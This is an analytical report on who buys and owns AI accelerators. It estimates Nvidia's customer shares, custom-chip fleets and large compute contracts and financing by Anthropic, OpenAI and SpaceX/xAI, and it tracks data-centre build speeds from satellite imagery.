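The unidentified company seems less likely to be Oracle, the other obvious candidate, even though Oracle's estimated share of Nvidia's revenue is similar. Oracle was already one of the large clouds, and the unidentified company bought only $285 million of hardware in the quarter ending July 2025, when Oracle was filling the Abilene site. Such uneven purchases look more like those of a company that buys in bulk for one or two sites.

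SpaceX is therefore the most likely candidate, although Munster put it at about 3% of Nvidia's total revenue in the quarter ending April 2026, whereas the subtraction based on Nvidia's tables gives 6%. If so, a fairly new buyer went from 5% to 9% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in a year and briefly reached Meta's share.

### Custom chips change the ranking

Microsoft was Nvidia's largest customer in 2024 and 2025, but Google owns the most AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google owns around 25% of the AI computing power sold since 2022, and that TPUs provide about three quarters of Google's total. The other hyperscalers depend mainly on Nvidia.

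Custom chips also make ownership more concentrated, because Google and Amazon kept all of theirs. The five hyperscalers held about 60% of the computing power of Nvidia chips at the end of 2025, but 71% of the world total, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The 71% may be slightly low, because Epoch AI leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's custom chips.

Hyperscalers have also bought most of AMD's accelerators. Omdia estimated that Meta bought about half of AMD's MI300X chips in 2024, Microsoft 30% and Oracle just over 10%. Epoch AI treats the Meta and Microsoft figures as upper estimates, because it would be unusual for two customers to buy 80% of a product. For 2025, it puts Meta's share at between 30% and 60%.

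Hyperscalers with their own chips still compete for Nvidia's. An industry analyst cited by Epoch AI said Google had to install large numbers of GPUs because it couldn't get enough TPUs to fill its data centres. udn's *集邦：北美CSP買輝達GB/Rubin方案 今年AI推論算力將躍升1.2倍* (2026) reports TrendForce's forecast that Trainium will make up at least 40% of Amazon's own AI servers in 2026, so up to 60% could use other chips, including Nvidia's. In August 2026 Nvidia said Amazon would deploy another 2 million GPUs by July 2028, or about a million a year.

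The first large direct sale of TPUs to an outside company is to Anthropic. Broadcom's chief executive spoke of supplying Anthropic with 1 gigawatt of TPUs in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that this is roughly 600,000 chips, assuming about 1,700 watts for each TPUv7, including its share of the server and network equipment. It estimates that these chips would be 10% to 20% of the year's TPU production.

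DIGITIMES expects Anthropic to receive 135,000 high-end AI servers in 2026, according to 聯合新聞網. At about four TPUs per server, that would be 540,000 chips, within about 10% of Epoch AI's figure. This separate forecast gives Epoch AI's figure some support, although some of the servers may not contain TPUs.

### The division in 2026

DIGITIMES' forecast for 2026 covers all designers, including the makers of custom chips, but it counts servers:

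| Buyers | Share of high-end AI servers, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Large North American clouds | 68% (78% in 2025) |
| Neoclouds | 17% |
| Leading AI laboratories | almost 6% |
| Chinese clouds | 4% |
| Others | about 5% |

DIGITIMES forecasts growth of 56%, to 2.37 million servers in total. On that forecast, the large clouds' purchases would rise from about 1.2 million servers in 2025 to 1.6 million, while everyone else's would more than double, from around 330,000 to 760,000. Each group would take about half of the additional servers, whereas the large clouds bought more than three quarters of the total in 2025.

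Anthropic's 135,000 servers would be 5.7% of the market, nearly all of the AI laboratories' share. Anthropic enters the ranking of buyers in eighth place. Google and Amazon remain first and second, while Oracle and SpaceX move up to third and fourth, ahead of Microsoft. Nebius, a neocloud, grows faster than any other buyer, more than fourfold.

Microsoft had been Nvidia's largest customer, so its fall in the ranking is striking. However, the ranking covers one year's purchases, not total fleet size, and it leaves out each server's computing power and the capacity Microsoft rents from neoclouds.

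SpaceX's rank in the DIGITIMES forecast is harder to reconcile with other evidence. To rank above Anthropic, SpaceX must receive more than 135,000 servers, or over 540,000 accelerators at four per server. The reclassified company's spending in the quarter ending April 2026 would have bought only about 100,000 Blackwells. If that company is SpaceX, either it bought far more in the rest of the year or the forecast is too high.

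The categories may also make the smaller neoclouds' share look larger than it is. Anthropic accounts for almost all of the laboratories' share, so DIGITIMES must have put SpaceX in another group. If it counts SpaceX as a neocloud, SpaceX alone would make up at least a third of the neoclouds' 17%, leaving much less for the many smaller companies.

TrendForce expects the five hyperscalers to take more than 60% of Nvidia's rack systems in 2026. That is a little above their share of Nvidia's revenue, even though Nvidia's hyperscaler group now includes another company. Both figures can be right if smaller customers buy a larger share of their chips in ordinary eight-GPU servers than the hyperscalers do.

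### Intermediaries, rentals and joint ownership

All of these shares depend on tracing hardware through server makers. In the year to January 2026, about 20% of Nvidia's total revenue came from customers headquartered in Taiwan. Nvidia attributed an estimated 76% of the data-centre part of that revenue to end customers in the United States and Europe. It bases such estimates on purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data, so it has better information than an outsider would, but the estimates aren't a record of deliveries.

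Smaller buyers are harder to trace. DIGITIMES says that second-tier cloud companies prefer to buy from established server brands, whose share of high-end AI servers will exceed 20% in 2026, and that Dell alone will ship almost 300,000 of these servers, up 162%. Suppliers can recognise a hyperscaler's order by its size, but when a smaller company buys from Dell, analysts may know only that Dell sold a few thousand servers, not who bought them. Some chips, including those smuggled to China, also change hands after the first sale, so Nvidia may have attributed them to a different customer.

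Epoch AI counts different owners' chips at different stages. Its hyperscaler figures come from Nvidia's revenue, which includes chips that server makers haven't yet delivered. Its figures for xAI come mainly from data centres already in operation. For CoreWeave, it starts from operating capacity and adds an estimated 79,000 GPUs that were waiting for power at the end of 2025. The method therefore tends to understate xAI's holdings relative to those of the hyperscalers.

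Ownership of a data centre and its chips can be divided. At Abilene, Oracle reportedly buys the accelerators, Crusoe and Blue Owl own all or part of the site, and OpenAI uses the computing power. Outside investors share ownership of Colossus 2, SpaceX's newer data centre near Memphis, but Epoch AI assigns all of it to xAI for simplicity.

The company using the chips may be larger than the one that owns them. *NVIDIA Wins Exclusive SpaceX Pact For Space-Based AI Servers* (Leong, 2026) reports that hosting agreements with companies including Google helped to more than triple SpaceX's quarterly AI revenue. Nvidia also says that hyperscalers are renting from neoclouds to supplement their own data centres. Some of the chips that appear to have gone to newer companies are therefore being used by hyperscalers. The hyperscalers, in turn, buy some of their chips to serve OpenAI and Anthropic.

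### How much supply is open to a newcomer

Past shares suggest how many accelerators one buyer might obtain. The table applies those shares to the roughly 7 million accelerators that Nvidia is likely to ship in its financial year ending January 2027.

| Share of Nvidia's supply | Who has reached it | Accelerators per year at 2026 volumes |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | Microsoft, 2024 and 2025 | 1.5 million |
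| 13% | Meta, 2025 | 900,000 |
| 9% | Amazon and Google, 2025; the reclassified company, year to January 2026 | 600,000 |
| 5% | The reclassified company, year to January 2025 | 350,000 |

A newcomer that wanted a million Nvidia accelerators within a year would need 14% of the supply, slightly more than Meta's estimated share in 2025. No new buyer is known to have held that large a share for a full year. An order for 100,000 would take only 1.4%, and dozens of neoclouds already buy from Nvidia at various scales. CoreWeave, the largest of them, owned about 4% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but it built that fleet over several years.

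Roughly a quarter of the world's supply of high-end accelerators goes to buyers other than the large North American and Chinese clouds. ACIE customers accounted for 44% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue from February to October 2026. If they receive the same share of its chips over the full year, they will get about 3 million. Anthropic's TPUs bring the total to around 3.6 million, or 23% of the 15.8 million high-end accelerators that DIGITIMES' figures imply for 2026. DIGITIMES' own breakdown of servers gives these buyers 28%.

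Most of that quarter will probably go to neoclouds. Nvidia expects their total capacity to grow from about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 8 gigawatts a year later. At 2 kilowatts per accelerator, the additional 5 gigawatts would power 2.5 million chips, or more than 80% of what ACIE customers are likely to receive. That would leave about half a million for all the other companies, universities and governments that buy directly. The estimate is rough, because chips shipped in one year often start work in the next, but it suggests that a newcomer would mostly have to buy chips that would otherwise go to neoclouds, or rent from them.

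Nvidia has a reason to sell some of its chips to new buyers. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia invests in neoclouds partly to prevent a few powerful customers from dominating the market. Government-backed "sovereign AI" projects, which often belong to neoclouds outside the United States, also provided 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, and this business more than tripled in the year to July 2026.

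But Nvidia also considers whether buyers can pay. It expects roughly a quarter of its business in the next financial year to come from AI laboratories that need its financial support, through investments or guarantees, and the rest to come from customers that have investment-grade credit ratings or the backing of a company that does. A new buyer with neither would have to persuade Nvidia to share the financial risk before it could expect a large allocation.

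## Evidence from orders, contracts and rentals

Large buyers reserve chips, buildings and rented capacity long before they use them, so contracts indicate how much future supply is already taken. In November 2025 Nvidia's executives cited more than $500 billion in outstanding orders for Blackwell and Rubin, according to *Nvidia's $57 billion quarter shows the AI boom isn't slowing down* (Jacobs, 2025). If Nvidia meets its latest forecast, its data-centre revenue for the 15 months after October 2025 will be roughly $450 billion. Some of the $500 billion may have been for systems Nvidia had already delivered, but customers had probably claimed most of the next year's supply by November 2025.

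### How an order works

A large order usually starts with a forecast of how many accelerators the buyer will need and when. The seller uses these forecasts to reserve wafers, memory and packaging. In August 2026 Nvidia expected its supply to cover about 85% of the demand its customers had forecast for the next financial year. Buyers who expect rationing have a reason to ask for more than they need, so the true shortfall may be smaller.

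The seller also wants assurance that the buyer will pay. In April 2026 Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and it may have to add more, according to CNA's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Other contracts use take-or-pay terms or a guarantee from a financially stronger company.

The seller then allocates part of its output to the buyer and delivers it in instalments. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic procures computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. Making an accelerator takes only about half a year, so queueing, construction and installation probably take up much of that time. Data-centre space also becomes available in stages. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) describes a 20-year lease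 of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, which the data-centre company TeraWulf will deliver across 2027 and 2028. At 2 kilowatts per accelerator, the site would hold about 200,000 accelerators.

Orders can change before delivery. Epoch AI notes that by August 2024 Google had ordered 400,000 GB200s, worth about $15 billion. Buyers later cancelled or delayed some early GB200 orders, so a count of Google's fleet can't simply include all 400,000.

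### How sellers divide scarce chips

Nvidia's $32 billion of agreements with neoclouds depend on those companies securing finance and getting their equipment running, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). Nvidia can reduce or drop some of the commitments if a partner misses its deadlines, according to IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*. Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, described land, power and buildings as critical.

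These conditions apply where Nvidia carries part of the financial risk, so they don't prove that it ranks ordinary cash orders the same way. Still, a seller that can't fill every order has good reason to favour buyers with finished buildings, because chips in a warehouse earn the buyer nothing and leave it less able to pay for the next batch. Anthropic's strategy fits this logic. According to the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic secures data-centre capacity early and defers larger spending on accelerators.

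Sellers may also favour companies in which they have a stake. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, CoreWeave and xAI, all of which use its chips. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Broadcom's double role as supplier and lender creates "potential conflicts of interest" that could affect Anthropic's access to computing power. The company raises a similar concern about Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which supply it while developing rival models, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

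A prospectus lists many things that could go wrong, so these warnings aren't evidence that any supplier has held chips back. Hyperscalers also don't get all of the newest hardware first. Nvidia attributed part of its sales growth in the October 2026 quarter, Rubin's first quarter of volume production, to shipments of Rubin systems to neoclouds. But those neoclouds may include companies that Nvidia finances, in which case a newcomer without such ties might wait longer.

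### Five large agreements

| Buyer and supplier | Announced size | Timing | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google TPUs | Up to 1 million chips, then about 3.5 GW more | 2026, then from 2027 | Mostly non-cancellable leases |
| OpenAI, Nvidia | At least 10 GW | First Ohio building due in 2028 or early 2029 | Partnership, with guarantees for 4.25 GW in Ohio |
| OpenAI, AMD | 6 GW | First gigawatt due in late 2026 | OpenAI has committed to use the capacity |
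| Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft | Initially 1 GW | Microsoft contract starts November 2026 | At least $44.9 billion owed to Microsoft |
| Anthropic, Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Until 2033 | Amount reported as an upper limit |

**Anthropic and Google's TPUs.** ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* reports that in October 2025 Anthropic announced plans to use up to a million more TPUs through 2026. Broadcom was to supply 1 gigawatt of them, or roughly 600,000 chips. Its chief executive said in March that deliveries were "off to a very good start", according to Verdict's *Broadcom expands chip deals with Google and Anthropic* (2026). In April the companies added about 3.5 gigawatts from 2027, although Anthropic's use of this capacity depends on its continued commercial performance. Anthropic also has about $161 billion of equipment leases connected with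 Broadcom, and neither side can cancel them unless there is a default.

Broadcom's output is large enough to make the 2026 target plausible. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You estimates that the company shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. That makes nearly 1.3 million in six months, but Google's own data centres also needed some of them.

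In 2025 Nvidia announced a "strategic partnership" to deploy at least 10 gigawatts for OpenAI. Nvidia mentioned no price, delivery dates or obligation to buy in its results statement, so the announcement is closer to a statement of intent than an order. Ten gigawatts would power about 5 million accelerators, roughly 70% of what Nvidia is likely to ship in its current financial year.

A more detailed commitment followed in August 2026, when Nvidia agreed to guarantee about 4.25 gigawatts of data centres in Ohio. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026) reports that OpenAI will lease the nine buildings for 20 years and fill them almost entirely with Nvidia systems. Each building would hold about 240,000 accelerators on average. A guarantee takes effect only when its building is finished. Nvidia expects the first to do so in its financial year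 2029, which begins in early 2028, so the Ohio site will add nothing to OpenAI's capacity in 2026 or 2027.

OpenAI has committed to use 6 gigawatts of AMD accelerators. The companies expected the first gigawatt to come online in the second half of 2026, but that target isn't evidence that the chips have arrived. The first gigawatt would be about 500,000 chips, at least as many as AMD probably sold in all of 2024.

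**Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft.** In November 2025 Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft and to take up to a gigawatt of Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin systems. Nvidia planned to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, according to tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez*. The minimum payments to Microsoft cover November 2026 to May 2033. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) puts the minimum at $44.9 billion, up from $31.4 billion in an earlier draft of the prospectus.

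Nscale, a neocloud, will rent Nvidia chips to Anthropic for up to $44.6 billion. Anthropic has a similar contract with Lambda, another neocloud, which is worth $41.3 billion and lasts until 2034. Anthropic doesn't have to order these chips itself, but Nscale and Lambda still have to obtain them and find somewhere to put them. The contract values aren't a measure of how much of that capacity is running.

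### From gigawatts to chips per year

At Epoch AI's figure of about 1,700 watts per TPUv7, Anthropic's 3.5 gigawatts would power:

3.5 billion watts ÷ 1,700 watts = about 2.1 million TPUs

The yearly rate depends on how long the deliveries take, which the companies haven't specified. The table compares the rates for three possible delivery periods with Broadcom's recent pace of 800,000 TPUs a quarter and with the 8 million chips that DIGITIMES expects Google's programme to ship in 2027.

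| Deliveries take | TPUs per year | Share of Broadcom's recent pace | Share of DIGITIMES' 2027 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.1 million | 64% | 26% |
| 2 years | 1 million | 32% | 13% |
| 3 years | 690,000 | 21% | 9% |

Delivering the chips within one year would be very hard at today's output but manageable if production grows as DIGITIMES expects. The number of chips could also be lower, because newer TPUs may draw more power. At 2,500 watts each, 3.5 gigawatts would power only 1.4 million chips.

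Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion to a five-year TPU lease. If that lease covers the 3.5 gigawatts, it costs about $36 billion per gigawatt. Mediafax's *Google și Anthropic, un acord privind serviciile cloud* cites an industry estimate that a 1-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion, of which $35 billion typically goes on chips. The lease's cost per gigawatt is close to that chip cost, which roughly supports the 3.5-gigawatt figure.

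The lease works out at about $60,000 per TPU, five times Epoch AI's estimate of what Google pays for a TPUv7. The two prices aren't directly comparable, since the lease probably includes networking equipment and finance costs, and the chips will be newer. Even so, the gap suggests that Anthropic pays much more than Google does.

### Firm commitments and headline totals

The first four agreements total about 21.5 gigawatts, enough for nearly 11 million accelerators at 2 kilowatts each. That is more than two thirds of the high-end accelerators DIGITIMES' figures imply for the whole industry in 2026. However, almost half of that capacity comes from OpenAI's partnership with Nvidia, and deliveries will continue for years.

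Dollar totals are just as hard to interpret. In September Reuters reported that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. In October MarketWatch estimated that the total could reach $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns that the two figures cover different things, because the later one combines firm commitments with potential spending.

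Anthropic's own total was $895.4 billion on 2 November. About $213.8 billion of this was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, facilities and regulatory approval. The remaining 76%, roughly $680 billion, had no such qualification. The total excludes the $125 billion to $150 billion of TPUs that Anthropic expects to receive from 2028 to 2031.

By 10 November the total had reached $900.9 billion, but $70.7 billion of it, about 8%, falls due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The annual figure is more useful for estimating near-term chip demand, although it also covers power and buildings.

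Sellers' expected sales can also far exceed their signed leases. Broadcom expects to sell 32 gigawatts through the start of 2028, with Anthropic accounting for about half, or 16 gigawatts, according to The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO's Big Winner*. At $36 billion per gigawatt, Anthropic's $161 billion of Broadcom leases would cover only about 4.5 of those 16 gigawatts. The rest may include TPUs that Anthropic will rent through Google, or sales that Broadcom expects but hasn't yet secured.

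### Finance as a limit

At $50 billion per gigawatt, a data centre with 100,000 accelerators would cost about $10 billion and one with a million would cost $100 billion. The per-gigawatt estimate dates from October 2025, before some of the recent increases in memory prices, so the cost is probably higher now. The larger data centre would cost more than either the $75 billion SpaceX raised when it listed its shares in 2026 or the $84.6 billion Anthropic expected from its own listing and a private share sale.

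Most newcomers would therefore need to borrow, lease or find a partner. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't yet started. Its landlords and chip lessors raise the money, which they can do because Anthropic has promised to pay them for years.

Lenders still want protection in case a tenant can't keep that promise. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that Anthropic's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade. In October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to fund a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover any shortfall between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center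 commitments* (2026). For example, if $10 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $5 billion, Broadcom would pay $2.25 billion and the lenders would lose $2.75 billion.

Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion for lease payments, at 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic misses revenue targets. But the loan may not help much in a crisis. Dina (2026), in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*, reports that certain defaults could make much of Anthropic's lease debt due immediately and restrict its use of the loan.

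A new company without a long financial history can sometimes rely on another firm's credit, if a bank will take the risk. Forkast describes a $1.3 billion letter of credit from J.P. Morgan for Volta, a seven-month-old startup. With a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay if its client doesn't. The sum is small compared with the cost of a gigawatt of data-centre capacity.

Chip sellers can fill the same role, within limits. Nvidia could lose up to $118 billion on its guarantees, including up to $105 billion on the Ohio site. Kress said many neoclouds and AI laboratories were growing faster than their balance sheets could support. She also said Nvidia was "rigorously evaluating" further investments and guarantees, so future buyers may find its help harder to get.

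### Renting chips that already run

A buyer can avoid most of the wait by renting. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity at the two Colossus data centres, according to the SpaceX prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). The capacity increased in stages during May and June, when Anthropic paid a reduced fee. Anthropic gained a large amount of computing power within about two months, compared with the 12 to 18 months it usually allows.

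The agreement runs until May 2029 and would cost nearly $45 billion over its full term, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports. But the original terms let either side end it with 90 days' notice. This helps a tenant that needs accelerators for only a year, but the tenant could also lose them before it has replacements. Later filings put Anthropic's possible spending with SpaceX at up to $120.5 billion.

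Renting chips to expand a cluster quickly has also become more expensive. Kress said that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips were paying up to twice their original rate, and that rates for the B300 had risen more than 60% since its introduction.

Anthropic ran into this problem when demand for its models exceeded its contracted capacity. It bought $5 billion of short-term computing capacity, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, according to its prospectus. High prices for older chips suggest that little good capacity is idle. A newcomer would probably have to outbid an existing tenant at renewal or find an owner, like SpaceX, willing to rent out chips it bought for itself.

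### Buying a company that owns a fleet

A company that buys another company gets its accelerators as soon as the deal closes. SpaceX became a major owner of accelerators when it merged with xAI, which had already queued for the chips at Nvidia.

Buying a neocloud would usually be less effective. CoreWeave had about 800,000 H100e at the end of 2025, but a buyer would also take on its debts and its contracts with tenants, including a multi-year deal with Anthropic reportedly worth $6.8 billion. The buyer would collect the rent but could use the chips itself only as contracts ended, unless it paid tenants to leave. The best target for a buyer that needs chips quickly is a company that uses its own chips for its own work and can stop that work to free them.

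### When several companies announce the same chips

If Microsoft buys Nvidia accelerators and rents them to Anthropic, all three companies can announce the same chips. The Ohio site creates the same double-counting problem, because Nvidia, OpenAI and the site's developer, SB Energy, can all include its 4.25 gigawatts in their plans.

Nvidia also rents data-centre capacity, which it uses to design chips and develop its own models. In October 2026 it had $102 billion of commitments for cloud services and data-centre leases. If it rents its own accelerators from a cloud company, they can appear both in its sales and in the capacity it has reserved. Its $390 billion of commitments to suppliers is separate, and Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026) points out that these aren't customer orders.

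Company filings don't always contain enough information to remove the duplicates. Three direct customers accounted for 36% of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter, but they may be server makers. Another company bought TPUs and leased them to Anthropic, and Cape Fear Advisors found details of its financing spread across four other companies' filings. Cape Fear Advisors also found a $6.8 billion CoreWeave deal that appeared in a press release but in none of CoreWeave's filings with the US securities regulator. An analyst using only filings would miss that deal, but adding up press releases risks counting other deals twice.

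The safest approach is to count chips at only one stage, such as delivery by the designer, and to use rental contracts only to work out who is using the chips.

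## Evidence from clusters that have been built

Satellite images show when a company clears the land for a large data centre, finishes the roofs and installs the cooling equipment, so completed sites are good public evidence of how fast a buyer can turn an order into running accelerators. The images don't show the chips, so outsiders have to infer their number from a site's power and cooling, and from what the companies say.

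### How outsiders measure a site

Epoch AI's public database covers 99 AI data centres. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, SemiAnalysis also tracks sites by satellite but sells the results to companies. The Federation also notes that Epoch's published method doesn't explain in detail how to read the images, which makes that step hard for others to repeat.

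Three features distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby substation that connects it to the grid. Epoch AI counts and measures the cooling units to estimate IT power, the electricity that servers and network equipment draw:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, for example, the images show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists their water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

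Such close agreement is unusual. Where Epoch AI could compare its model's result with another figure, the result was between 77% and 118% of that figure. The team expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying equipment causes larger errors. The team first estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The method also fails for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no visible cooling units.

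A company's own chip count gives a better estimate:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The extra 14% covers the other IT equipment. For example, SpaceX's prospectus describes a cluster of 110,000 GB200s with 210 megawatts of server power, which implies 239 megawatts of IT power. Usually no chip count is available, so Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from the power. It guesses the type of chip from what the owner bought a quarter earlier, and a wrong guess can change the result more than an error in the power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records a revision in November 2026 that cut the estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e. The power estimate fell by only 1%, and the cut was mostly due to the team changing its view of which chips were there.

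Permits are most useful for learning about future plans. Backup generators normally need an air-quality permit, which lists their number and size, but companies change their plans, and some of the largest sites have backup for only part of their load. Company statements can settle a question that images can't, but some companies call a site "operational" when it starts drawing power and others when the chips start working. Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and chose 147.

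Secondhand figures need particular care. Heffernan, in *SpaceX*, cites Epoch AI's database for 1,632 megawatts of live IT power at Meta's Hyperion site in October 2026. But the largest site in Epoch AI's ranking has 1,246 megawatts, so the Hyperion figure is probably a projection.

Dates are uncertain as well, because outsiders can't see inside a finished building. By default, Epoch AI assumes that chips start running 150 days after the roof is complete, or later if power or cooling is still missing. In April 2026 it was counting four buildings at Abilene as operational when Oracle, which owns the chips, implied in a post that only two were. Epoch AI then moved the start date for the other two from 1 April to late May. It chose the new date partly because that gave those buildings the same construction time as the first one, so their similar construction times aren't independent evidence.

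Independent trackers can also disagree about which site is ahead. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch ranked Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the first to reach 1 gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

### Observed speeds

The table gives packages first and H100e in brackets. "Start of work" means the first visible work on the site.

| Project | Start of work | First large group running | Later totals | Average added per month after the first group |
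|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, xAI | April 2024 | August 2024: 25,000 (25,000) | September 2024: 100,000 (100,000); February 2025: 200,000 (200,000); July 2025: 230,000 (276,000), unchanged in June 2026 | 18,000 (22,000) to July 2025 |
| Colossus 2, xAI | February 2025 | October 2025: 110,000 (278,000) | April 2026: 220,000 (556,000); June 2026: 440,000 (1.1 million); September 2026: 550,000 (1.4 million) | 39,000 (99,000) |
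| Abilene, Oracle for OpenAI | May 2024 | September 2025: 50,000 (127,000) | December 2025: 100,000 (255,000); May 2026: 200,000 (509,000); September 2026: 300,000 (764,000); November 2026: 400,000 (1 million) | 27,000 (68,000) |
| New Carlisle, Amazon for Anthropic | February 2024 | June 2025: nearly 500,000 (300,000) | December 2025: 714,000 (471,000); March 2026: about 1 million (686,000); October 2026: (818,000) | about 60,000 (43,000) to March 2026 |
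| CoreWeave, all sites | Many sites | End of 2023: 53,000 | End of 2024: 250,000; end of 2025: 497,000 (800,000) | 18,500 |

The two Colossus sites had their first chips running about four and eight months after work began. Abilene and New Carlisle took about 16 months. xAI started with existing buildings at the Colossus sites, while the other two projects started with bare land.

Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

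### Colossus 1 and the 122 days

xAI says that others told it to expect a 24-month build for its first data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and that it finished in four. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats the claim and gives the time as 122 days. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* shows work starting on 24 April 2024, when a road appeared on the site, and 100,000 H100s running on 2 September, 131 days later. The claim therefore looks roughly right. However, images can't confirm that 100,000 chips were working, so the end date probably depends on xAI's own statements.

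The 122 days exclude several slow steps. xAI didn't have to put up a building because it moved into a 750,000-square-foot former Electrolux factory. It also supplemented the grid with gas turbines, and ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* reports that it used a loophole in the US Clean Air Act to run up to 35 of them for a year without a permit. The grid connection grew much more slowly than the cluster. The site's second substation was almost connected in March 2025, and the third wasn't visibly connected until February 2026.

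Many of the Nvidia chips must also have been in production before work began in Memphis, because making an accelerator takes longer than the whole project did. A buyer that ordered only after finding a building would need chips already in production to match this schedule.

xAI also says that it doubled the cluster to 200,000 GPUs in another 92 days, as Heffernan reports. In Epoch AI's timeline, 168 days separate the first 100,000 from the second. The company may have started counting when work on the expansion began, rather than when the first half was finished.

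A cluster cannot always run all its installed chips. Epoch AI estimates that while xAI was replacing air-cooled chillers with cooling towers in September 2025, the site could support only 209,000 of its 276,000 H100e. Adding chips in stages also left Colossus 1 with a mixture of Hoppers and Blackwells. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* reports that this mixture made the cluster inefficient for training xAI's Grok models, so the company rented it to Anthropic.

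### Colossus 2

In March 2025, xAI bought a million-square-foot warehouse in Memphis for its second site. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites SemiAnalysis as saying that 200 megawatts were running six months later. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives a slightly later date, with the first 110,000 GB200s probably running by 19 October. In early September, the site had enough chillers for 200 megawatts, but some of its gas turbines were not fully connected.

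In January 2026 Elon Musk, who runs the company, announced that Colossus 2 was the world's first gigawatt training cluster, according to 24.KG's *Компания Маска первая в мире преодолела порог в 1 гигаватт вычислений*. ServerNews reports that satellite images showed enough cooling for only about 350 megawatts, and Epoch AI put the IT power at 239 megawatts. The site also had seven 35-megawatt gas turbines. It didn't approach a gigawatt until June, so Musk's announcement was about five months early if he meant running chips.

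SpaceX, which now owns xAI, gives investors a quarterly figure for its installed GPUs multiplied by their power draw. According to Heffernan, this was 1.4 gigawatts at the end of June 2026, up from 0.4 gigawatts a year earlier. Epoch's estimates for the two Colossus sites that month, made using a very different method, total about 1.3 gigawatts. The one-gigawatt increase over the year corresponds to almost 40,000 Blackwells a month.

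On 25 September Musk said that Colossus 2 had 550,000 GPUs running. He expected another 220,000 the following week, 220,000 in November and, with luck, a final 220,000 by late December. Epoch AI's latest estimate for the site, 1.475 million H100 equivalents, corresponds to about 580,000 Blackwells. This estimate supports Musk's September count but doesn't yet include most of the chips he expected the following week.

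The full schedule would add 660,000 GPUs in about three months, more than five times the site's average pace. It would also take roughly a third of the accelerators Nvidia ships in a quarter, unless many of the chips were already in storage. About 420,000 of the GPUs are planned for two new sites across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute than Google's entire lifetime* says that the buildings there are going up quickly, but that photographs don't show whether they contain any racks.

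### Abilene, New Carlisle and CoreWeave

Abilene grew more slowly than early estimates suggested. Epoch AI's ownership data showed about 250,000 H100e there by September 2025. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* now estimates that about half of that capacity was there in September, when only the first of eight buildings was fully operational, and that the rest was added in December.

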